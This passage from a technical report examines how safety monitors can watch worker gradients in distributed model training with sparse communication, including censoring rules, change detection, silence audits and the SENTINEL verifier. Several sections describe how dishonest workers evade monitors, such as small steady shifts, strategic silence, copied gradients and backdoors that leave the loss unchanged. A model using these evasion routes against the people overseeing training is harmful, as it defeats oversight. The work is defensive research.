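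Mini-batch noise also affects a monitor trigger less, because a monitor that watches one direction picks up only the noise along that direction. If noise with a norm of 10 spreads evenly over 10,000 directions, the typical amount along each is 0.1.

### Withholding the weakest evidence

Under Rago and colleagues' censoring rule, a sensor withholds a reading if its likelihood ratio $\ell$ falls inside one particular interval. For a safety monitor, $\ell$ is how probable the reading is after a harmful change, divided by how probable it is normally.

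There is only one interval because the server can't tell withheld readings apart. It has to give every silent round the same ratio,

$$\lambda=\frac{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{harmful change})}{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{normal})}.$$

Sending a reading replaces $\lambda$ with the true ratio $\ell$. The information this adds, per unit of the sending budget, is

$$\ell\ln\frac{\ell}{\lambda}-\ell+\lambda,$$

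where information means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio after the change. The gain is zero at $\ell=\lambda$ and grows in both directions from there. A sensor with a limited budget should send the readings with the largest gains, and the ones it keeps then form an interval around $\lambda$.

Suppose a score normally has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its mean rises to 1 when a worker's data become harmful. If the worker may send 10% of its readings in normal times, the best rule is to send those above 1.28. The withheld interval has no lower end here because very low readings add less information per message than high ones. The probability of silence is 90% normally and 61% after the change, so $\lambda$ is 0.68. The server gets about two thirds of the information it would get from all the readings, compared with a tenth if the worker sent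 a random 10% of them.

The proof that a single interval is best covers only independent sensors. He and Varshney also use a single interval for dependent sensors, but as an assumption. Workers that train the same model are not independent, so the interval is a sensible choice for them but not one proven to be best.

### Detecting a change with few messages

Training runs for thousands of rounds, and a worker may turn harmful in any of them. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change while keeping false alarms rare. The standard method, CUSUM, adds up the evidence and starts again from zero whenever the total becomes negative:

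$$W_k=\max\left(0,\;W_{k-1}+\ln \ell_k\right).$$

In a silent round, the server uses $\ln\lambda$ instead of $\ln\ell_k$. In the example, a reading of 2 adds 1.5 to the total and a silent round subtracts 0.39, so silence counts as weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2014) simulated this shift from 0 to 1 in *Quickest Change Detection with a Censoring Sensor in the Minimax Setting*, with an average of about 6,500 readings between false alarms. When the sensor sent 10% of its readings, the worst-case delay was only about five readings longer than when it sent all of them. Random sending at the same rate did much worse. They also proved that, as false alarms become very rare, the best censoring rule uses the whole sending budget and withholds only readings that fall within a single interval. The budget applies only before the change, and in the example the worker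 sends 39% of its readings afterwards.

The server can improve on a fixed rule by asking for more readings when evidence of a change grows. *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (Ren, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) describes a method in which sensors withhold some readings while the CUSUM total is below a low threshold and send everything when it is above. The server switches modes with a single bit, which it could easily add to the model it broadcasts in each round of training. In tests with three sensors whose mean shifted by only 0.5, detection came about 1.2 steps later than with full communication when the sensors sent 40% of readings, and 7 steps later when they sent 10%. The 10% test had about 10,000 steps between false alarms. In theory, for any sending rate above zero, the extra delay becomes negligible relative to the total delay as false alarms become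 rarer.

With many workers, the number that will turn harmful is usually unknown. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (Liu, Zhang and Mei, 2015) simulates 100 sensors. Each sensor runs its own CUSUM and reports the total only if it is at least $b$. Setting $b=\ln(1/\eta)$ keeps the average share of sensors that report in normal times at or below $\eta$. The table gives the average number of steps until an alarm when the mean of the affected sensors rises from 0 to 1. False alarms occur about once in 5,000 steps.

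| What the server compares with its alarm threshold | Sensors reporting in normal times | 1 sensor affected | 10 affected | 100 affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | All | 23.3 | 12.4 | 8.7 |
| Sum of all totals | All | 52.1 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Sum of the amounts above $b$ | At most 60.7% | 48.2 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| Sum of the amounts above $b$ | At most 10% | 33.9 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Sum of the amounts above $b$ | At most 1% | 25.2 | 8.4 | 4.4 |

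Sending less can even speed up detection. When only one of 100 sensors is affected, the sum of all totals includes noise from the other 99, and censoring removes most of that noise.

If the server looks only at the largest total, censoring need not add any delay. The alarm threshold for that rule was 11.27, so a sensor could withhold every smaller total without affecting the result. It would then report in at most about 1 of 78,000 steps in normal times. An honest worker could therefore run the whole test for individual harm itself and send nothing until it had an alarm to report.

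These results assume that messages arrive. Ren and Shi consider lost messages in *Decentralized detection with censoring sensors over a packet-dropping network*, where each sensor chooses between high and low transmission power instead of between sending and staying silent. In distributed training, workers can instead confirm each silent round with a few bytes, as suggested earlier.

Those few bytes could contain the score itself. A wireless sensor saves energy by withholding a reading, but a worker saves almost nothing by withholding a 4-byte score when its gradient is 144 GB. It makes more sense for workers to send their scores every round and use the censoring rule to decide when to also send the gradient, which the monitor needs to check the score and run other tests.

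### Conditions that workers can check alone

A monitor may also need to watch the workers' average, because that average determines how the model changes. No worker has the current average, but the monitor can turn a limit on the average into a limit for each worker.

*Sketch-based Querying of Distributed Sliding-Window Data Streams* (Papapetrou, Garofalakis and Deligiannakis, 2012) gives an example from network security. Each node in a network counts the recent messages to a target machine and warns a coordinator if the count exceeds a limit. The limit can be the node's fair share of what the machine can handle. If the machine can handle 9,000 messages and nine nodes have a limit of 1,000 each, any overload must push at least one node over its limit.

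Geometric monitoring, which Izchak Sharfman, Assaf Schuster and Daniel Keren presented in a 2007 paper, extends this idea to functions of vectors. Let $c$ be the average of the workers' stale gradients. Under LAG, workers can calculate it from the last model step. Each worker adds its own change since its last upload:

$$x_m=c+(g_m-\hat g_m).$$

The average of all the $x_m$ is the workers' true average gradient $\bar g$. The designer chooses a safe zone, a convex set of gradients that would not raise the alarm. A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points, and therefore also the average of any of its points. If every worker's $x_m$ is in the safe zone, $\bar g$ is too, so each worker can check its own $x_m$ and upload nothing as long as it is inside.

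Suppose the mean projection of nine workers' last uploads is 0.20 and the alarm is at 0.40, so the safe zone contains all gradients with a projection below 0.40. A worker stays silent as long as its projection has risen by less than the allowance of 0.20 since its last upload. If all nine are silent, the mean has also risen by less than 0.20, so it is still below the alarm. When a worker uploads, the mean of the last uploads changes, and the server has to broadcast a new allowance.

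A worker may have to report even when the mean isn't close to the alarm. If one worker's projection has risen by 0.25 and the other eight have each fallen by 0.03, the first worker has to report, although the true mean is still only 0.201. The server can resolve this without contacting everyone. It polls a second worker, whose projection has fallen by 0.03, so the average rise for the two is 0.11. It then raises the first worker's limit to 0.34 and lowers the second's to 0.06. The two limits still average 0.20, so the guarantee holds, and each worker is 0.09 below its new limit.

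If no worker uploads under this rule, we can draw a conclusion only about the mean gradient, and only along the direction the monitor watches. All nine gradients could have changed completely in every other direction. The mean can also be safe while one worker is harmful, as in the secure-aggregation example with one worker at 0.60 and eight at 0.15. If those were the last uploads, the first worker could rise to 0.79 without reporting. A monitor that also looks for individual harm needs a second condition that compares each worker's own projection with the alarm threshold.

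Some safe regions aren't convex. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm when the average gradient's cosine similarity with a dangerous direction reaches 0.5, meaning the angle between them is at most 60 degrees. The alarm region is a cone, and the gradients outside it don't form a convex set. The designer could choose a smaller convex zone inside the safe region. To use the whole region instead, each worker can check the ball whose diameter is the line segment from $c$ to $x_m$, and stay silent if no point in the ball would raise the alarm.

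At least one of these balls always contains $\bar g$. A point $z$ is outside worker $m$'s ball exactly when

$$\langle z-c,\;z-x_m\rangle>0.$$

If $\bar g$ were outside every ball, the average of these products over all workers would be positive. But the average of the $x_m$ is $\bar g$, so the average product is $\langle\bar g-c,\;\bar g-\bar g\rangle=0$. At least one ball must therefore contain $\bar g$, and if no point in any ball triggers an alarm, $\bar g$ doesn't either.

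In two dimensions, let the dangerous direction be the first axis and let $c=(0,1)$. A worker with $x_m=(0.50,1)$ has a ball of radius 0.25 whose center is 0.28 from the cone, so the worker stays silent. At $(0.55,1)$, the radius is 0.275 but the distance is only 0.26, so the worker reports, although its own cosine similarity of 0.48 is still below the alarm. Finding the worst point in a ball with billions of dimensions can be hard when the score is complicated. If the score has a Lipschitz constant $K$, the worker can instead check whether the score at the center plus $K$ times the radius is below the alarm.

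### Measuring drift with small sketches

Workers that take many local steps can apply the same kind of condition to their models. *Efficient Decentralized Deep Learning by Dynamic Model Averaging* (Kamp, Adilova and colleagues, 2018) tests dynamic averaging, in which each worker sends nothing while the squared distance between its model and the last jointly averaged model is at most $\Delta$. While every worker is within this limit, their average squared distance from their current mean is also at most $\Delta$, because the mean is the point that minimizes that average. If a worker exceeds the limit, the coordinator asks more workers for their models until the average of the models it has received is back within the limit. On MNIST, one version matched the accuracy of averaging after every step with half the communication. Unlike a fixed schedule, dynamic averaging also increases communication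 when the workers' data suddenly change.

*Adaptive Communication Bounds for Distributed Online Learning* (Kamp, Boley and colleagues, 2019) points out that a worker must move at least $\sqrt\Delta$ from the reference model before it violates the condition and reports. If all models are reset to their average after each violation, the number of violations is therefore at most the total length of the workers' paths divided by $\sqrt\Delta$. By the same reasoning, if a projection moves by 0.01 per round for 100 rounds and the allowance stays at 0.20, the worker reports at most five times.

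These local conditions can cause needless communication when all the models move together. Federated Dynamic Averaging (FDA) avoids this by estimating the spread of the models directly. If $\Delta_m$ is worker $m$'s pseudo-gradient so far, the spread of $M$ workers is

$$\text{Var}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\|\Delta_m\|^2-\|\bar\Delta\|^2.$$

After every local step, each worker sends the norm of its pseudo-gradient and a sketch, a short summary of the whole vector. The server uses these to estimate the spread and ends the round when it exceeds a threshold. The workers upload their models only after the round ends. AutoLoCo's controller uses the same two quantities, but only at the end of a round.

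A sketch consists of sums of a vector's entries, each with a random sign. For the vector $(3,4)$, the sum is either $\pm7$ or $\pm1$. The squares are 49 and 1, and their average of 25 is the squared norm. A sketch uses many such sums to reduce the random error. If all workers use the same signs, the average of their sketches is the sketch of their average, so the server can estimate $\|\bar\Delta\|^2$ without receiving any full vectors. In the experiments in *FDA-OPT* (Theologitis, Samoladas and Deligiannakis, 2026), the sketch for a 1 GB model takes up about 10 KB.

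The original FDA needed a threshold that was hard to choose, and workers had to exchange sketches after every step. FDA-Opt adjusts the threshold automatically and allows longer gaps between sketches. When fine-tuning language models, it matched the performance of fixed-schedule methods with at most half the communication, even with settings tuned for those methods. It also reached a training loss five to ten times lower in the same number of rounds. But a round can include more local steps under FDA-Opt, so the lower loss doesn't show that it learns more from the same computation. The models tested were also much smaller than Covenant-72B.

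A monitor could read this small message in every step, but the spread is a poor measure of harm. If all workers make the same harmful change, the spread is zero. It also barely changes when only one worker is harmful. Suppose eight workers have perpendicular pseudo-gradients of norm 5, which gives a spread of 21.9. If one of them adds a harmful component of 0.5 in a new direction, the spread rises by 0.027. A 10 KB sketch has room for about 2,500 numbers, so its estimate of $\|\bar\Delta\|^2$ has a typical error of about 3%, or 0.09, which is more than three times the rise.

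The sketches would be more useful if the server kept them separate and used them to estimate projections. It can sketch a dangerous direction with the same random signs and compare the result with a worker's sketch. For a pseudo-gradient of norm 5, the typical error is about $5/\sqrt{2500}=0.1$. This is too large for an alarm at 0.40 if the last score was 0.20, but a 1 MB sketch would reduce it to 0.01. At the upload limit assumed for Covenant-72B, sending 1 MB takes less than a tenth of a second. The server could also store the sketches and later check a direction nobody had thought of during the run, as long as the test is a projection and the worker computed its sketches honestly.

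### How little communication is enough

No protocol can make these summaries arbitrarily small. In *Tight Bounds for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, Woodruff and Zhang (2011) study $k$ sites that each receive part of a data stream and a coordinator that needs a statistic of all the data. To estimate the number of distinct items with a relative error of $\varepsilon$, they need on the order of

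$$\frac{k}{\varepsilon^2}$$

bits, apart from logarithmic factors. The squared norm of the sum of the sites' vectors has a lower bound of the same form. Both apply even if the coordinator needs the answer only once. For nine workers and an error of 1%, the formula gives 90,000 bits, or about 11 KB. The unknown constant factor could change this a lot, but it does show that halving the error quadruples the minimum cost.

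The bounds apply to data that only accumulate. The entries of a gradient can also fall, and in that case tracking some statistics continuously can take as much communication as there are entries. Felber and Ostrovsky (2015), in *Variability in data streams*, explain what makes tracking expensive. For an integer quantity $f$, they add up its relative changes:

$$v=\sum_t\min\left(1,\left|\frac{f(t)-f(t-1)}{f(t)}\right|\right).$$

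The algorithm needs on the order of $kv/\varepsilon$ messages. Over 1,000 steps, a quantity that alternates between 100 and 101 has a variability $v$ of about 10, while one that alternates between 1 and 2 has a variability of 750. Both change by 1 in every step, but the second needs up to 75 times as many messages for the same relative error $\varepsilon$.

A monitor with an alarm threshold doesn't need the exact score when the score is far from the threshold, but workers must report more often as it gets close. If the mean projection in the nine-worker example is 0.38 instead of 0.20, each worker's allowance shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02, and fluctuations of 0.05 are enough to cause frequent reports. Fresh gradients are also most useful to the monitor then.

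### Choosing between the triggers

A monitor trigger can't replace the norm trigger if the server reuses stale gradients. A gradient could change by any amount perpendicular to the monitored direction without causing an upload, so the convergence proofs would no longer apply.

Uploading only after a rise can even push the model in the harmful direction. Suppose two workers both last uploaded a projection of 0.20. One rises to 0.50 and uploads, while the other falls to $-0.10$ and does not upload, because only a rise can cause an alarm. Their true sum is still 0.40, but the server uses $0.50+0.20=0.70$. To prevent this, workers could also upload after an equally large fall, or the server could exclude uploads caused by the monitor trigger from training. With the second option, workers have to store separately what they last sent to the monitor and what the server last used for training.

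Combining both triggers gives the designer more freedom. The table compares what the monitor can rule out when a single worker uploads nothing, given a last projection of 0.20 and an alarm at 0.40.

| Upload rule | Highest possible projection during silence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| LAG, radius 1.0 | 1.20 | The monitor may miss an alarm |
| LAG, radius reduced to 0.20 | 0.40 | Uploads after a movement of more than 0.20 in any direction |
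| Monitor trigger only | Just below 0.40 | No convergence guarantee |
| LAG with radius 1.0 and a monitor trigger | Just below 0.40 | Extra uploads near the alarm, and workers must know the test |

Reducing the radius to 0.20 would require lowering LAG's total weight from 1 to 0.04. With a monitor trigger, the radius can stay at 1.0. If the server uses the extra uploads in training, they replace stale gradients with exact ones, so the bounds on LAG's error still hold.

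The worker also has to store what it tests. A direction that involves every parameter takes 144 GB for the 72-billion-parameter model, and a hundred of them would need 14.4 TB. A rank-1 direction in a single weight matrix takes about 10,000 numbers, so watching a few of these takes much less storage. Tests that run the model on fixed texts need less storage but more computation. Giving workers the test also makes it easier for a dishonest worker to avoid an alarm.

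For LAG or CSGD, using both triggers seems best if the monitor has a reliable score. Large runs with a fixed schedule have no norm trigger, so workers could send scores and sketches after every local step, and the monitor could request a full copy of the model when the scores or sketches look suspicious.

Every monitor trigger depends on someone specifying the harm in advance. If the specification is wrong, a worker's silence can be misleading. In the earlier example, the worker sends readings above 1.28 because the designers expect harm to raise the mean from 0 to 1. If the harmful change instead lowers the mean to $-1$, the worker sends only 1.1% of its readings, compared with 10% normally. CUSUM counts the extra silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.

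The specification doesn't have to be exact. *Robust and locally-optimum decentralized detection with censoring sensors* extends censoring to signal and noise distributions that are not perfectly known, and Liu and colleagues developed a version for shifts of unknown size and sign. But someone still has to choose which scores to watch for a shift. A harm that leaves all of those scores unchanged won't trigger an upload under any of these rules, so the monitor also needs some uploads that don't depend on its scores, such as random audits.

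## Checking workers that break the rule or stay silent on purpose

Random audits are also necessary because every inference from silence depends on the worker being honest. A Byzantine worker can stay silent whatever its gradient is. In the nine-worker example, an honest worker that stayed silent under CSGD after an upload with a projection of 0.20 could have a projection of at most 0.329, but a dishonest worker's could be 5.

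Silence also makes free-riding easy. A free-rider collects the benefits of taking part, such as payment or access to the model, without doing the work. Under LAG, it can upload one gradient, stop computing and still count as a worker, because the server keeps reusing that gradient. The old gradient also harms the model by continuing to push it in the same direction. An honest worker's gradient would normally change as the model changes, which would fire its trigger and send the server a new gradient.

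The 2018 LAG paper left attacks to future work. Most research since then has focused on limiting the damage a Byzantine worker can do to the model, and little of it on checking whether a silent worker had a good reason to be silent.

### Limiting each worker's influence

Robust aggregation replaces the average of the workers' gradients with a statistic that a few extreme values can't dominate. The coordinate-wise median, for example, takes the median of the workers' values for each entry of the gradient. If five workers report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100 for one entry, the average is 20.84 but the median is 1.1.

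Suppose that at most $f$ of $n$ workers are Byzantine. An aggregation rule $F$ is $\kappa$-robust if, for every group $S$ of $n-f$ workers with average gradient $\bar g_S$,

$$\|F(g_1,\dots,g_n)-\bar g_S\|^2\le\frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|g_i-\bar g_S\|^2.$$

The server doesn't know which workers are honest, so the condition has to hold for every group that might be the honest one. For each such group, the left side is the squared error of the aggregate and the right side is $\kappa$ times the spread of the group's gradients. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists formulas for $\kappa$. The trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each entry and averages the rest. With nine workers, the formulas give the following values.

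| Byzantine workers among nine | Median | Trimmed mean | Smallest $\kappa$ any rule can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 120 | 4.0 |

No rule can give such a guarantee once half the workers are Byzantine. Even below that limit, the guarantee weakens as the honest workers' gradients diverge. Suppose seven honest gradients have norm 3 and are perpendicular to one another. Their average has norm 1.13. With two Byzantine workers, the bound for the median allows an error of 7.8, and even the smallest possible $\kappa$ allows an error of 1.76. Such a case is plausible because pseudo-gradients in language-model training are often almost perpendicular.

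The designer also has to guess $f$ for many of these rules. If two workers send huge values and the trimmed mean drops only one value from each end, the other huge value stays in the average, and the attackers can make the error as large as they like. Guessing too high is safer but reduces accuracy. With no Byzantine workers, the smallest possible $\kappa$ is 0.125 for a rule that can tolerate one and 0.8 for a rule that can tolerate four.

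This theory mostly concerns attacks that make the model worse overall, and Chen, Zhang and Huang explicitly exclude backdoors. The bound on the aggregate holds for any upload, but robust aggregation still lets small shifts through, and these may be enough for a backdoor.

### Small shifts that add up

A Byzantine worker can keep each upload within the normal variation of honest gradients and push in the same direction every time. No single round looks suspicious, but the shifts accumulate in the model. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) explains that robust aggregation alone fails against this attack and that workers must also reduce the noise in their uploads, usually by sending momentum, a running average of their gradients.

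If each new gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the momentum average, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.23. A steady shift of 0.5 is half a standard deviation in a single gradient but more than two in the momentum. Because a steady shift is easier to detect over many rounds, the monitor should keep a running total of what the server has applied on behalf of each worker, including every reuse of a stale gradient, as well as scoring each new upload.

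History matters even more when few workers upload. Suppose seven honest workers each upload in 8% of rounds, independently of one another, while two Byzantine workers upload in every round. The Byzantine workers then outnumber the honest uploaders in about 90% of rounds, and in those rounds they control a median taken over only the new uploads. The server must include the silent workers' stale gradients in the median to restore the honest majority.

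Otsuka and colleagues do something similar in DeMoA, where the server chooses at random which workers take part in a round. The server stores every worker's last momentum and applies the robust rule to all the stored values. If workers take part with probability $p$ and a new gradient has weight $\alpha$, the server multiplies an absent worker's momentum by $1-\alpha p$ in each round. With $\alpha p=0.05$, the stored value halves in about 14 rounds, so a free-rider's influence fades. In tests that trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% Byzantine workers and only 10% of workers taking part per round, DeMoA was the most accurate method, and existing methods failed.

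DeMoA's guarantee doesn't carry over to a trigger rule, however, because it requires the server to choose the absent workers at random. Under a trigger rule, absences depend on the gradient, and a dishonest worker can choose when to be absent. Fading a silent worker's old gradient would also hurt LAG, because an honest worker stays silent when that gradient is still roughly right at full strength.

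### Robust methods that send less

Two recent methods combine robustness with smaller messages, but both need a message from every worker in every round. In *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), each worker compresses the change in its momentum, for example by sending only the largest entries. The server adds this change to its stored copy of the worker's momentum and aggregates the copies robustly. Byz-EF21-SGDM, as the method is called, works with any batch size. Its proof assumes smooth losses, limited noise, limited differences between honest workers and fewer than half Byzantine workers.

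The squared gradient norm then falls to a level of order $\kappa G^2$, where $G^2$ bounds how much the honest workers' true gradients differ. No method can do better in general. An earlier method needed exact gradients and reached a level of order $(\kappa+\sqrt\kappa)G^2$, which is about 2.6 times as high when $\kappa=0.4$.

*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) uses cyclic gradient coding to make honest workers' messages more alike, so that robust aggregation works better. Every worker has a copy of the whole dataset, split into as many parts as there are workers. In each round the server assigns $d$ parts to every worker, with overlaps, and the worker sends the average of their gradients. With nine workers and $d=3$, the average squared distance between an honest message and the overall mean falls to a quarter of its value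 at $d=1$, but each worker does three times as much computation. A second version also compresses the messages. The method requires an honest majority, and it is unsuitable where workers must keep their data private.

Only one recent training method, from *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Dong, 2026), covers event-triggered silence when some workers are Byzantine. Dong knows of no earlier analysis of lazy uploads in that setting. Control engineers have combined event triggering with Byzantine resilience for a different purpose. *Event-Triggered Resilient Consensus of Networked Euler-Lagrange Systems Under Byzantine Attacks* (Fu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), for instance, studies how networked mechanical systems can reach agreement.

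In Dong's method, LAG-FRPG, each worker has its own model, and a penalty pulls that model and the server's model toward each other. The worker uploads changes in the gradient of this penalty, whose norm can never exceed a known limit. It stays silent in round $k$ if the squared change since its last upload is at most

$$\tau_k=\frac{\tau_0R^2}{(k+2)\ln(k+2)},$$

where $R$ is the limit on the norm and $\tau_0$ is a constant. The server stores the last value for each worker and scales it back whenever it exceeds $R$. A Byzantine worker can therefore send anything, or nothing, and still pull the server's model no harder than an honest one could.

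The threshold depends only on the round number, so a monitor can always compute the silence radius. But with the settings from the main experiments ($R=0.5$ and $\tau_0=100$), the radius starts so large that no honest worker can upload in the first 27 of 2,000 rounds. It falls to about 0.04 by round 2,000.

The proof covers smooth, strongly convex losses, a trusted server and reliable connections. It doesn't need an honest majority, but the remaining error grows with the square of the number of Byzantine workers, so four can cause four times as much error as two. Dong tested the method on linear models with 7,850 parameters, using ten honest workers and two Byzantine ones. The table shows accuracy after 2,000 rounds under an attack whose messages stay within the normal range of honest ones.

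| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAG-FRPG | 88.7% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Byz-EF21-SGDM | 89.7% | 81.4% | 80.8% | 67.8% |

The norm limit matters most against very large messages. Under such an attack, accuracy on MNIST was 85.8% with the limit and 3.5% without it. In longer runs of 20,000 rounds with a lower threshold, workers uploaded in 22% of rounds on MNIST and 27% on Fashion-MNIST. By the end, these rates had fallen to 8% and 11%.

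These results show that a designer can protect a small model against workers that withhold uploads on purpose. But they don't help a monitor determine what a silent worker is doing, because the server treats a missing upload as "no change" and never checks whether the trigger should have fired.

### A procedure for checking silence

A designer can add that check with a few short messages per round and an occasional full upload:

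1. The server sends the model and a random seed that determines each worker's mini-batch.
2. Each worker computes its gradient and runs the trigger test. If it skips the upload, it sends a signed heartbeat, a short message with its identity, the round number and the words "no upload". The heartbeat also contains a hash of the unsent gradient.
3. Once all heartbeats are in, the server picks some silent workers at random and asks them to reveal their gradients.
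4. The server checks each revealed gradient against its hash and the trigger rule, and the monitor scores it like any other upload.
5. An auditor recomputes some of the revealed gradients from the same model, mini-batch and seed.

As in CADA, a worker must also upload after a fixed number of silent rounds, even if its trigger hasn't fired.

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. By sending the hash of its gradient first, the worker therefore commits to that gradient before it knows whether the server will ask for it. A worker that learned of the audit first could compute an honest gradient for that round only.

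| Check | What passing it shows | What a dishonest worker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed heartbeat | Someone with the worker's key was online and declared a skip | Send heartbeats without computing anything |
| Maximum silence | The stale gradient isn't older than the limit | Upload a false gradient when the time comes |
| Hash | The worker settled on one file before the audit | Hash any file at all |
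| Revealed gradient | That file is within the silence radius of the last upload | Invent a gradient that is close enough |
| Recomputation | The file is the gradient for the assigned mini-batch, within a tolerance | Supply harmful data, or train something else on the side |

The hash alone doesn't prove that a worker computed a new gradient. A free-rider can hash a copy of its last upload in every round. If the server asks for the file, the copy will match the hash, and it will pass the trigger test because its distance from the stale gradient is zero. Detecting the free-rider requires recomputing the gradient.

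If a worker refuses to reveal a gradient, the server has to count that as a failed audit, perhaps after some allowance for crashes. Otherwise a dishonest worker would disconnect whenever the server picked it.

### What the audits cost

Suppose honest workers upload in 8% of rounds, as at the end of Dong's longer runs on MNIST, and the server audits 2% of silent rounds. The traffic relative to full uploading is

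$$0.08+0.92\times0.02=0.0984,$$

or about 9.8%. For the 72-billion-parameter model, that is an average of 14.2 GB per worker and round instead of 144 GB. The heartbeats and hashes add practically nothing. The maximum silence may add some uploads, but never more than one for each time a worker reaches the limit.

If a worker breaks the rule in 100 silent rounds and the server picks each round independently, the probability of at least one audit among them is

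$$1-0.98^{100}\approx0.87.$$

| Share of silent rounds audited | Traffic compared with full uploading | Audited at least once in 1 bad round | In 10 bad rounds | In 100 bad rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 9.8% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 5% | 12.6% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 17.2% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

These are the probabilities that an audit takes place, not that it detects a violation. If an audit detects a violation only half the time, the chance of detection is 63%, not 87%. An audit without recomputation would never detect the free-rider with the copied gradient, no matter how often it was run.

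Random audits are much better at catching persistent cheating than a single harmful round. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) reject random checks for their setting because some attacks ruin training within a few iterations. A designer should therefore also limit each worker's influence, so that a cheating worker cannot ruin the model before an audit catches it.

Audits can also deter free-riders. If 2% of silent rounds are audited and every audited violation is recognized, a free-rider is caught after 50 silent rounds on average. Cheating becomes unprofitable if a caught worker loses a deposit worth more than the computation saved over those 50 rounds. In an open run, the deposit also discourages an expelled worker from coming back under a new name.

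Even one audit takes a long time on a slow connection. At the upload limit assumed for Covenant-72B, revealing a full gradient would take 2.9 hours. The worker could instead hash its gradient in blocks and combine the hashes in a tree, which lets the server verify any block without receiving the others. The server could then request a random 1% of the blocks, which would take about 105 seconds to upload. It can estimate the total squared distance by multiplying the sample's squared distance by 100. This works well if a change is spread over the whole gradient, but a change confined to one block has a 99% chance of being missed.

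### Recomputing a gradient

At the same rates, the auditor would recompute at most 1.84% of the workers' gradients. Duplicating all the work would double the computing power needed.

The auditor must use the same mini-batch as the worker, because mini-batch noise alone can easily exceed the silence radius. The server should choose that mini-batch, because the same noise could otherwise let a worker find one whose gradient is close to its last upload.

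Even with identical inputs, two honest machines rarely produce exactly the same gradient. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and sometimes the timing. The auditor therefore has to compare its own gradient with the revealed one and allow for small differences, because even an honest worker's hash would rarely match the auditor's.

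That tolerance widens what a silent worker can hide. If it is $\varepsilon$, an audited worker's true projection can be as high as

$$0.20+0.129+\varepsilon$$

in the nine-worker example. Silence then rules out an alarm at 0.40 only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.071. To set the tolerance, the designer should have honest machines of every permitted type compute the same gradients and measure how far apart the results are. An operator that controls all the hardware can avoid the problem by forcing a fixed order of operations, usually at some cost in speed.

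Recomputation also requires access to the worker's data. This is easy when every device has the whole dataset, as in cyclic gradient coding. When the data are private, the auditor has to run inside trusted hardware at the worker, or the organizers have to do without this check. If the data themselves are harmful, the recomputed gradient will still match, so the monitor is still needed to detect that harm.

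### SENTINEL: comparing workers with a running average

SENTINEL avoids recomputation. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed it for pipeline training, where the model's layers are split into stages and each worker holds the layers of one stage. The previous stage sends a worker the intermediate results for a batch, called activations, and the worker processes them and passes its own results to the next stage. Gradients of these activations travel back through the stages in reverse order. Several workers share each stage and process different batches.

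Trusted verifiers sit between the stages and keep a running average of what the workers in each stage send. They compare every message with that average using four measures, including the share of entries with the opposite sign. A worker that exceeds the threshold on any measure gets a violation, and five violations lead to a ban. One violation expires after 100 clean steps in a row. Extreme deviations lead to an immediate ban.

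The main experiments trained a 600-million-parameter language model on 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. The detection scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of banned workers that were malicious) with recall (the share of malicious workers that SENTINEL banned).

| Test | Malicious workers | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 attacks on activations, one at a time | 25% | 88–100% |
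| 12 attacks on gradients, one at a time | 25% | 0% for four attacks, 86–100% for the others |
| Mixed attacks, three datasets | 37.5% | 87–90% |
| Mixed attacks on activations, 4 billion parameters, 176 workers | Not all active at once | 80% |

The four attacks that SENTINEL missed completely did limited damage. They raised the validation loss from about 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99, whereas some of the other attacks pushed it above 10 when no verifier was present. Dolatabadi and colleagues take this as support for their theorem that an attack staying below a fixed threshold can shift the result only in proportion to that threshold. This is less reassuring for a safety monitor, because a backdoor can leave the loss unchanged, and the researchers list backdoors among the threats that SENTINEL doesn't address.

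The comparison with a simpler method is the best evidence here for using history. When the verifiers compared messages only with the current round's average, 23% of banned workers were malicious and the loss rose to 6.25. With the running average, every banned worker was malicious and the loss was 3.83. But that average covers the whole stage, so the comparison doesn't show how much a separate history for each worker would add.

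False accusations can still be a problem. In one test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, only 37.5% of the banned workers were malicious. SENTINEL also needs 1,000 steps with only honest workers to set its thresholds. The first and last stages must be honest, and every stage needs an honest majority. Random assignment guarantees that majority only in large stages. For 16 stages of 100 workers, the paper's formula allows about 528 malicious workers out of 1,600 with 95% confidence. For 16 stages of eight, as in the main experiments, the formula gives no guarantee, so the researchers fixed the number of malicious workers in each stage.

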